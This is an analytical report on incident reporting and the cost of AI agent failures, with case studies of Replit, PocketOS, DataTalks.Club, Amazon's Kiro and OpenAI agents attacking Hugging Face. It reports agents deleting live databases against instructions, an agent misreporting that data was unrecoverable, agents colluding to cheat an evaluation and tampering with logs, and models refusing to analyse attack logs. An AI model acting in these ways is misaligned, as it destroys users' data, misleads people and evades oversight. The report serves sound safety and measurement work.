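# Incident reporting and the cost of AI agent failures: which regimes would produce usable data

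## What would count as usable data on the cost of AI agent failures?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to run code, send messages or make payments. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answers, an agent acts by itself, so its mistakes show up directly as missing files, wrong transfers or stopped servers. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 253 incidents from 2025 and 2026 gathered from public reports. A coding agent later did much the same to PocketOS, a case that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue.

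Nobody knows the total cost of AI agent failures. Public incident databases rarely if ever give exact dollar costs, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents. Its lead author works for an AI insurer.

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies, which changes the counts. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats near misses as incidents, and so does the AI Incident Database. Legal definitions, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares, mostly require that harm has occurred. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers only events that lead to one of four listed kinds of harm. California's "critical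 safety incident" also includes one kind of event that may not have hurt anyone yet, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

An agent often involves two companies, which EU law calls the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses the system in its own work. Either may write a postmortem, which is a company's account of a failure it was involved in, covering what happened, why, and what the company changed.

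Four kinds of reporting might supply the missing figures.

- The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes providers report serious incidents involving high-risk systems (those in listed uses such as recruitment or medical devices) and the most capable general-purpose models.
- California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require a handful of developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report critical safety incidents to the state.
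- Confidential near-miss reporting, which American aviation has had since 1975, would let people who work with agents describe close calls to a body with no power to punish them.
- Companies publish postmortems of their own accord, in whatever form they like.

Legal reporting duties are narrow. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of AI deployments worldwide were not covered by any incident reporting framework as of May 2026.

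### The costs at stake

Lost data is the most obvious harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and found deletion in 39% of them. Among cases where the reports made clear whether the files could be recovered, 40% involved permanent loss. The loss was total in 23% of cases and partial in 17%, where users lost, for example, work not yet saved to version control. The sample mixes real accidents with demonstrated exploits, so these percentages don't measure how often agents delete files.

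Data loss costs money even when every file is recovered, because engineers spend hours restoring and checking the backup, and the business may be offline meanwhile. The cost of an incident should therefore include repair work and downtime. Wrong payments are easier to price, since the bank statement shows the amount and the only unknown is how much the payer recovered.

Agent failures can also harm people who never chose to use the agent. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which reported on an investigation by the research institute METR. Insurers separate such harm from a policyholder's own losses because it reaches the policyholder as a legal claim, often years later. Injury and death also lead to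 such claims. Trout and colleagues think the worst cases are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025, though their examples come from advanced AI in general, including chatbots.

Violated rights have no market price. If an agent exposes someone's medical history or screens out job applicants by ethnicity, the size of any fine or settlement may have little to do with the harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker instead grades incidents from 1 to 5 on ten dimensions of harm, including privacy and civil rights. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these grades as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so adding grades together produces a meaningless total. Usable data on agent failures therefore needs to record financial losses separately from harm to people, with the number of people affected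 and a severity grade for the harm.

### Expected loss, with an invented example

For the money column the standard tool is expected loss:

expected loss = exposure × frequency × average severity

Exposure is the amount of agent use in which failures could occur, measured, for example, in task runs or hours of operation. Frequency is the number of loss events per unit of exposure, and severity is what one event costs. Trout and colleagues base an insurance premium on the product of these three quantities, then adjust it for the system's design, the sector, and the chance that one fault hits many customers at once.

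In a hypothetical month, agents perform two million task runs, and one in 50,000 ends in a loss. The 40 losses average $5,000 each, for a total of $200,000, or $0.10 a run. One more loss of $2 million that month would raise the total to $2.2 million, or $1.10 a run, although the number of losses would rise only from 40 to 41.

A regime that receives reports only of losses above $1 million would record 1 of those 41 events and 91% of the money lost that month. In most months it would record nothing. If the $2 million event happens once every two years on average, the long-run cost is about $0.14 a run, and about 70% of that comes from small losses the regime doesn't record. Complete records over a short period can miss large losses instead. Someone who logged every event for a single year would have about a 60% chance of seeing no large loss, and would then estimate the cost at $0.10 a run.

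Doing this calculation with real figures requires records of six things, and each can be used to test a reporting regime.

| Test | What has to be on record | What goes wrong in the example without it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The amount, in money where a price exists | 41 events could mean $205,000 or $2.2 million |
| Bearer | Who was left with the cost after refunds and compensation | A customer and the deployer that compensated it both report the same $2 million, and the total comes to $4.2 million |
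| Cause | Error, misuse, attack, or an aim nobody gave the agent | Nobody can tell whether backups or defences against attack would have prevented the 40 small losses |
| Exposure | How many runs the events came from | 40 events in 2 million runs look the same as 40 in 20 million |
| Coverage | The reporting threshold, and the share of qualifying events that people in fact report (the reporting fraction) | If 10 of the 40 small losses reach the register, the rate appears to be one in 200,000 |
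| Access | Whether outsiders can obtain and use the figures | The provider knows that a run costs $1.10, and its customers and insurers do not |

### Where the figures go missing

A missing loss figure can mean that a failure cost nothing, that its cost is unknown, or that the cost was not disclosed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents against the risks that companies disclose in US securities filings, but could not tell whether an incident missing from the disclosures had cost the company nothing or had caused a loss it did not disclose. A form can remove some of this ambiguity by making the reporter mark the amount as known, estimated or unknown, as the template proposed by Sidhu and colleagues does for economic damage, but someone still has to fill it in. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related records and included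 a field for bands of financial loss, but left that field out of its analysis because too few sources contained the information needed to complete it.

Exposure, or how much the systems are used, is even harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw incident counts mix up at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. A doubling of the count could come from any of them. For most kinds of AI harm, usage figures do not exist or are not public, so researchers use proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses such proxies as denominators to turn counts into rates.

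The template of Sidhu and colleagues has fields for economic damage and the number of people affected, but none for exposure, meaning how much agents are used. That is probably reasonable, since a person describing one accident rarely knows how many runs went well. The denominator for a failure rate has to come from elsewhere, most likely regular reports from providers. Trout and colleagues suggest that the volume of calls to a model, or of text it processes, measures exposure better than an insured company's size or revenue. Even that is rough, because a run that summarises a document counts the same as a run with authority to pay invoices, so the reports would have to split runs by what the agent could do.

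Coverage depends on the reporting threshold, which is stated in the rules, and on the fraction of qualifying incidents that are reported, which is usually unknown. Statisticians can correct for missing reports only if they have an independent estimate of how many there are. With agents, part of the gap exists because many failures go unnoticed, as the agent appears to work normally while its output is plausible but wrong. Databases also typically file an incident under the date of the report, which can trail the event by days or months, so the latest month always looks better than it was.

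Developers and deployers already have the best records, detailed logs of their own failures, but not of each other's. Academic databases cover failures across the field but have little detail. Companies would not need to publish their logs, because monthly totals by cause and size of loss, along with the number of runs, would be enough for the arithmetic above.

A loss record without the date and the version of the system will soon be worth very little, because agents change so quickly. Trout and colleagues argue that historical loss data goes stale in months, and they would have insurers rely instead on tests of the current system. Performance evaluations would estimate how often it fails, and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) would find how bad a failure can get. They have a point about frequency, but loss data is still needed, because a test cannot show what a failure cost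 a real business or who ended up paying, and somebody has to check the tests against events. The same paper calls loss data the foundation of any insurance market.

### Why the cause needs its own field

Usable data has to separate four causes of failure. In ordinary error, the agent does its assigned task but misses a hazard. In misuse, a person directs the agent to do harm. In an outside attack, a third party takes over the agent, for instance by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In the fourth case, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

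Separating them matters because their losses grow with different things. Ordinary errors should rise roughly in line with use, so last year's rate is some guide to next year's. Attacks depend on what attackers stand to gain and how fast they adapt. In cases of misuse, the agent may work exactly as designed, and the remedy is to control who uses it. An aim that nobody gave the agent could appear in every copy of a model at once, which would break the example's assumption that losses arrive one at a time.

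The share of incidents that involve an attacker matters for spending on defences. Wang and colleagues collected 72 incidents that did real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. Defences against prompt injection work by detecting injected instructions, and these 62 incidents had none. But the proportion depends heavily on which incidents a collection includes. Wang and colleagues count only events in which an agent's own action did the damage or served an attacker. Kumar and colleagues also include cases where the AI system was the target, or where a person acted on its output. Their records of actual harm are split almost evenly, with 92 from attacks or attempted attacks and 87 from failures with no adversary.

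First reports also get the cause wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records, usually because a number, a date or a model's name was wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang and colleagues also tested the cause given in each report by rebuilding the incident offline in two versions, one with the hazard that the report blamed and one without. In the Replit case, the hazard was a set of software tests that ran on the live database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with that arrangement, and in none of the 15 sessions where the tests had a temporary database. Across 108 replications, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the hazard was removed.

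That is good evidence that the blamed cause is enough to produce the harm, but an investigator needs the company's records to establish what happened in the actual incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records needed, including logs of everything the agent received and did, its written reasoning, and details of the tools it used. Public databases draw largely on news articles and contain almost none of this.

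An incident form with a single box for "attack" would put the Hugging Face intrusion in the same category as an ordinary criminal break-in. It was an outside attack from the victim's side, but the attackers were a developer's own agents. The Washington Examiner describes about 1,200 of them exchanging messages on an unsanctioned board to work out how to get past a hacking evaluation. Passing the evaluation may have been an aim somebody gave them, with only the means their own, though the logs may not support that distinction.

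### Learning, accountability and measurement

Existing reporting systems either help others learn how to avoid failures or hold someone accountable for them through corrective orders or penalties, but they seldom do both. Wei and Heim, who reviewed nine safety-critical industries in the United States, suggest building separate systems because the two purposes call for opposing designs. A voluntary system depends on people being candid about their own mistakes, and they will not be candid with an agency that may fine them.

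Measuring losses is a third purpose, and a system built for learning or accountability will not serve it unless designed to. Learning requires detailed accounts of incidents, including near misses, which may be as instructive as disasters, but it does not require the number of uneventful runs. Accountability requires a named party and a breach of some duty, which tends to limit reporting to the most serious events. Measurement requires the amounts lost, who paid them, a broad cause, the number of runs, and a known rule for which events are included. It does not require detailed accounts, published names, or a report of every small loss. In the invented example, a random tenth of the small losses, about four a month, would give a fair estimate of the $0.10 after a year or two, provided that all the large losses were reported.

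## What do companies' own accounts of agent failures say about losses?

When an agent does damage, one of the companies involved often publishes the first detailed account, sometimes within a day. These postmortems are much better at explaining how a failure happened than what it cost. In the five cases below, the closest thing to a cost figure is a 10% increase in one developer's cloud-hosting bill.

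| Case | Loss | Duration | Who bore it | Recovery | Sum given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Three months of car rental bookings and customer sign-ups | About two days until the data came back | PocketOS, its rental customers, its hosting company | Complete, according to the host | None |
| Replit, July 2025 | Records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | Not stated | The user, to whom Replit offered a refund | Yes, though accounts differ on how | A refund of unstated size |
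| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Two and a half years of coursework | About 24 hours | The owner and his students | Complete | 10% on the cloud bill |
| Amazon Web Services, December 2025 | Use of one cost-tracking service in one region | 13 hours, according to the press | Amazon and the service's users | Service resumed | None |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Intrusion into its production systems, and into four accounts elsewhere | Several days | Hugging Face, the account owners, OpenAI | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion | None in OpenAI's first disclosure |

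### PocketOS: a loss that shrank in two days

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into mismatched credentials while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The volume held the live database and its backups.

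In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X the next day, the founder Jer Crane put the loss at three months of data, because his newest usable backup was that old. The rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars that Saturday, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database, and Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix. He had also contacted lawyers.

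A day later, the permanent loss had fallen from three months of records to little or nothing, and the remaining losses were labour and disrupted business. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Railway recovered the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive connecting with Crane. Railway's engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back up "with all their data". According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), the data came back "apparently in full". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) mentions only "a more recent backup", which could mean a small gap in the recovered data.

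Some later accounts did not update the reported loss. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler (2026) wrote on 4 May that PocketOS had restored its database from the three-month-old backup, but also quoted Railway as saying it had restored the user's data. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has an entry dated 27 April, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), that lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

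The OECD entry also gives a 30-hour outage, which is probably a misreading. Crane wrote his post roughly 30 hours after the deletion, and by then his customers were already working again from the old backup. PocketOS was therefore offline for an unstated part of those 30 hours, then ran with gaps in its records until Sunday, and then had any remaining clean-up to do. A loss estimate that multiplies an hourly cost by the length of the outage depends on which of these periods it uses.

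If Railway could restore everything in 30 minutes, much of the damage came from the two days before anyone did. Railway told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought someone was already working on the ticket. The agent's mistake and the support desk's mistake both caused losses, and neither Crane nor Railway tried to separate them.

Neither of them put a dollar figure on the damage. Crane's post contains one sum, $57,000, but it belongs to a different deletion that he cites as a precedent. A program that searched incident reports for sums of money could easily attribute it to PocketOS. A rough estimate of the customers' costs would also have required the number of rental firms that did emergency work and the hours each spent on it. Using invented figures, ten hours per firm at $30 an hour would come to $15,000 for 50 firms and $150,000 for 500. Crane presumably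 knew how many customers he had, and could have asked some of them about the hours.

Responsibility is just as unsettled, because four companies had a part in the failure: PocketOS, Railway, Anthropic and the maker of Cursor. Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed. He blamed Railway for letting a single unconfirmed request delete a live volume, for storing backups alongside the original data, and for issuing tokens with unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, but conceded that its setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. He also wrote that Railway had kept separate off-site backups, which its interface had made look unavailable.

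Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called the agent a "rogue customer AI", which places the fault with the customer. Crane later accepted one error, keeping a production key on a company computer, in a reply quoted by PC Gamer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. A register that relied on a single company's account would record different causes from Railway and Crane, and would have no entry if it relied on Cursor or Anthropic.

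### Replit and DataTalks.Club: two users' losses

In the Replit case, the first estimate of the loss came from the agent. The database it deleted in July 2025 belonged to SaaStr, which the investor Jason Lemkin founded as a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had destroyed months of work and that the rollback function would not restore the data, which was in fact recoverable.

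It is less clear who recovered the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin retrieved it manually, while SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Both could be true, since Lemkin may have used a backup that Replit kept. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded publicly two days after Lemkin's post and offered a refund. Neither outlet gives the size of the refund or the number of hours Lemkin lost. A refund would be a poor measure of the loss anyway, because it returns the price of the product, which can be far less than the value of the database it deleted.

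The agent's false statement is a problem for other postmortems too, because they quote agents' accounts of their own actions as evidence. Crane published a written "confession" in which his agent listed the safety rules it had broken, and he treated it as evidence. But a language model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The record of the commands the agent ran, which Crane also published, is much better evidence.

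The fullest loss record comes from a much smaller operation, the course platform DataTalks.Club, which lost its entire live infrastructure on 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs it, describes the failure in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud as empty and began creating duplicates. While cleaning these up, the agent unpacked an archive that Grigorev had copied over and replaced the current file with an older one that included the live course platform. It then ran the command that destroys everything listed in the file.

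Two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries disappeared at about 11 pm, along with the automatic backups. Around midnight, Grigorev paid for faster support from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform. Within half an hour, AWS staff found a surviving copy that he could not see. The platform was back online by 10 pm the next day, with 1,943,200 rows in one table.

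Grigorev is also the only author here who reports a continuing cost from the failure. The support upgrade added about 10% to his cloud bill, and he now restores a backup to a spare database every day to check that it works. He had put two projects on the same infrastructure to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised against it. He puts no figure on his own day of work or his students' day without the platform. He also doesn't give the size of his cloud bill. With that one number, readers could convert the 10% into dollars and price part of the loss, whereas the larger companies' accounts are missing more than one number needed for such an estimate.

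Grigorev also considered what would have happened without the surviving copy. He was planning a way to rebuild the course then in progress, but the older courses would have been lost permanently. This is useful for estimating severity because the same command could have caused a day's outage or a permanent loss, depending on a backup he did not know existed.

### Amazon: one event or two, and whose error?

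Amazon disputes a report that its AI coding agent caused an outage. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers let the agent, Kiro, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025, and that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon responded the day after the report that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it.

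The two versions differ mainly in what they call the incident. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro made the change. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper's sources added that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person. The outage therefore depended on both the agent's excessive access and its destructive action. If an incident form allowed only one cause, Amazon would enter "user error", while some of its employees would enter "AI agent".

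Even the number of incidents is in dispute. Amazon employees described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error, and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can just about be reconciled if something did go wrong but had no effect outside the company, though an outsider still cannot tell whether to count one incident or two.

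The December interruption's length, 13 hours, is little help in estimating its cost, because outages of similar length can differ enormously in cost depending on how many people needed the service and whether they could wait. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT, and the Financial Times judged the December interruption far less severe. Amazon's report that no customer got in touch suggests that the loss was small, but doesn't prove that there was none, because someone who finds a spending report unavailable may try again the next day.

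Another dispute, in March 2026, concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. Someone deleted a reference to generative AI from an internal document before the meeting where staff were to discuss it, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon responded that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Kumar and colleagues' broader definition would include this incident, but Wang and colleagues would leave it out of their collection.

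### Hugging Face: the victim reported first

Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attack had come from its models during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI took ten days from the weekend of the hack to tell Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that its security team had also discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not say when. The date matters for both blame and costs, because a victim that does not know who attacked it has to spend more on finding out.

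OpenAI gave no monetary figures in its first disclosure or its updates of 28 and 29 July, though it mentioned several things that cost money. Hugging Face's staff had to contain the intrusion and reconstruct what the agents had done. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and accepted slower research while it fixed the weaknesses. It also took an internal research model out of use. The companies involved could calculate the cost of much of this work from invoices and timesheets they already have.

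OpenAI's list of victims grew after its first disclosure. On 21 July it named only Hugging Face as a company whose systems its models had broken into. A week later it added four accounts on four other services. The agents had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that its models had accessed during other evaluations, without giving a number or describing the consequences. The known loss grew in this case but shrank at PocketOS, so a register that never updates its entries will understate some losses and overstate others.

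Hugging Face's own disclosure also didn't name the AI models that had refused to help it analyse the attack logs, describing them only as "frontier models behind commercial APIs". Tom's Hardware reported that they were two Anthropic models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Without the names of the models that refused, other companies could not learn from the disclosure which products might fail them during an emergency.

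This case is unusual because outsiders could examine what happened from inside the company responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety research groups, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

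The three investigators' remit was narrower than the incident. It covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and most of the work concerned the last seven. It excluded earlier episodes during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the eight days from 14 to 21 July, when Hugging Face went public and OpenAI identified itself. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, calls 7 to 13 July the period that OpenAI "defined as in-scope for this incident" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The company under investigation therefore had a large say in where the incident began and ended.

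Within that remit, the investigators learned things that outsiders could not have worked out from news reports. Greenblatt writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A postmortem of such an incident has to establish that its evidence is intact before relying on it, which was not an issue at PocketOS or DataTalks.Club. But the investigation was about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An equally careful study of the losses would also have needed access to Hugging Face and the four account owners.

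### How postmortems score as data

| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Poor | Authors give rows, hours and records, but no total in money |
| Bearer | Partial | Readers can usually tell who suffered, but not how much each party paid |
| Cause | Good on mechanism, poor on responsibility | Technical steps are often detailed, while the companies involved blame one another |
| Exposure | None | No author gives the number of agent runs |
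| Coverage | None | Companies choose which failures to publish, and nobody knows how many they leave out |
| Access | Good for reading, poor for counting | Most accounts are free to read, but they share no format |

Postmortems are best at explaining causes. Crane published the exact request that deleted his data, and Railway explained why its system had carried it out. Railway published its account four days after the deletion, and by then it had changed the system so that all such deletions wait 48 hours and users can undo them. Two days after Lemkin's post, Masad announced an automatic separation of test and live databases. A public account within a week is more useful for preventing the next failure than a complete one a year later.

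A company's first account of a data loss is a less reliable measure of it, because the company is writing when the damage looks worst. It may still have good reason to publish quickly. The recovery at PocketOS came after Crane contacted Cooper directly on X, and his post had more than 6.8 million views by the time ABC News reported the story. Suppliers, by contrast, have an incentive to play down the damage. Abdelwahab's account for Railway omits the rental firms' emergency work and the length of the disruption, and much of it describes Railway products that would be safer for agents to use. Crane's first figure is therefore likely to be too high for permanent loss, while Railway's account leaves out most of the other losses. An analyst would do best to take the data loss from Railway's later account and the disruption from Crane's earlier one.

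Costs to customers are the largest gap in these accounts, because the companies writing them seldom bear those costs. A company can work out its own staff time from its records. To find out what the Saturday cost the rental firms or what the lost day cost the students, it would have to ask them, and might then face claims for the amounts they name. That risk is a strong reason not to ask, especially for a company that has already consulted lawyers.

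Amazon told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is a claim about rates, but Amazon published neither the mistakes nor the number of changes made with and without AI. Employees told the newspaper, though, that the company closely tracked how many of its developers used AI for coding. The claim may well be true, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium without the unpublished figures.

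The lack of a common format is a smaller problem than unpublished failures, since a reader can extract dates and quantities by hand, as Wang and colleagues did for the public reports in their collection. Amazon says that it reviews operational incidents internally "irrespective of customer impact", so it probably has postmortems that include small failures and near misses. Yet the public learned of the Kiro outage only because employees spoke to a newspaper. Published cases can give an idea of how bad a failure may get and how it unfolds, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or what an average failure costs.

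## What do public incident databases record about agents and costs?

Public databases cover more companies than postmortems do, but most are collections of news reports, which makes them less useful for finding a failure rate than their breadth suggests. The standard entries in the two databases easiest for the public to search have no field for money lost or the number of people harmed, and neither database makes it easy to pick out incidents involving agents.

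### How an event gets in

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what to list. An entry needs only an alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. By mid-November 2026, the database had reached Incident 1828. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, as Wei and Heim point out, not from the companies that hold the logs.

The editors' research also affects which incidents the database includes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. Fake election videos in Kosovo had prompted Atherton, one of the editors, to search the local press and then look for earlier incidents. At least 15 of the new entries concern Kosovo, compared with 11 in Atherton's entire category for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how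 often harm occurs.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which automatically scans news from around the world. A language model writes each summary and explains why the event qualifies as an incident or hazard. The monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. It added roughly 160 entries each week, more than the AI Incident Database added in three months.

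Much of the difference comes from which entries the OECD's software includes. Of 20 entries dated 9 and 10 November, seven are hazards, meaning no harm has happened yet. One of these hazards is a forecast that AI will cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The 13 incidents include job cuts at the airline Qantas and a survey about rehired workers. Only two of the 20 entries describe damage by an agent acting for its own user or developer. In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, and in the other, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes.

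The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes any failure that a company keeps to itself, however much it cost.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database. It collects no incidents itself, so any failure missing from the database is also missing from the tracker.

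### What the fields contain

Eleven of the 20 OECD entries are labeled "Economic/Property" harm, but none gives the amount lost. The only sum in any of their summaries is £154 million, the size of a fraudster's fake takeover bid.

The AI Incident Database includes some sums of money, mostly for fraud. Of the 122 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, seven mention an amount of money, and six concern scams. The seventh is about a trading bot that an X user tricked into transferring $200,000 in tokens. Most of these cases involved an identifiable payment. A deleted database leaves no such record, so its cost is much less likely to appear in a headline.

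The closest the OECD monitor has to an agent field is "autonomy level", which its software fills in for 8 of the 20 entries. The field is a poor guide to whether an agent was involved. A search for high autonomy would return the OpenAI agent, but also TikTok's recommendation system and a proposed Bulgarian law on disability reviews. It would miss the case of the professor's lecture notes, which is labelled low autonomy. The AI Incident Database lets editors list "AI agent systems" among the technologies involved, which is a better guide if they do so consistently.

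Two published frameworks could give such entries more structure. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and is meant as a benchmark for incident reports in any country or sector. It uses the same definition of an incident as the monitor, which excludes near misses. The OECD's terms rank events by severity, from hazard and incident up to serious incident and disaster, without measuring it. In July 2026 the monitor still displayed a severity line. For a facial recognition system at Madison Square Garden, that line was "AI incident", which indicates only that harm occurred.

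The harm framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, which someone can observe, from intangible harm. It also separates harm that has happened from harm that may happen, and sorts both into categories such as physical injury and financial loss. These distinctions show how definite a harm is but give little information about its size. A $50 loss and a $5 million loss would both be classified as financial loss.

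The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET framework alongside several others, on the theory that reasonable people will classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the full database. A search for financial losses under the CSET framework would therefore find only incidents that had already been coded, and the total would grow as coders worked through the rest.

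MIT's tracker is the most serious attempt to grade severity, but reviewers disagree about the grades. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, which is encouraging for automation but a low standard for estimating losses. MIT attributes the disagreement partly to incomplete incident reports, which a better model can't fix.

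### One deletion in two databases

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 has an entry in both collections. The table compares AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* with the OECD entry.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A human editor, with three press reports attached | A language model |
| Who suffered | PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses | "Business" and "Consumers" |
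| Industry | Car rental, in the description | "Real estate" and IT hosting |
| Recovery | Railway, the hosting company, helped recover the data | Not mentioned |
| Downtime | Not stated | 30 hours |
| Cause | "Lack of capability or robustness", unintentional | The agent misinterpreted a routine task |
| Agent | Tagged "AI agent systems" | Called autonomous in the summary, but with no autonomy level |
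| Money, number of people affected, severity grade | None | None |

"Real estate" probably comes from misreading the summary's phrase "rental management platform". The error is harmless in one entry, but an insurer sorting thousands of entries by industry would charge this loss to the wrong customers.

The human-edited entry is clearly better and easier to check, because the database keeps copies of the press reports. In the stored PC Gamer article, Crane says he was up for two days straight helping customers get back online. A researcher could use that to estimate a rough labour cost, but the entry has no field for it.

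Neither database is built to count repeats. If a new incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as an existing one, the AI Incident Database calls it a "variant" and files it under the original number. This keeps the catalogue readable, but the number of incidents might not change if the same agent deleted a hundred more databases in the same way. One of the field's open problems, according to Sidhu and colleagues, is whether to count recurring failures as one incident or many.

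### The count of 698

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched social media instead of the news for incidents of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal its user or developer did not intend (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026, *Scheming in the wild*). It also included related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction.

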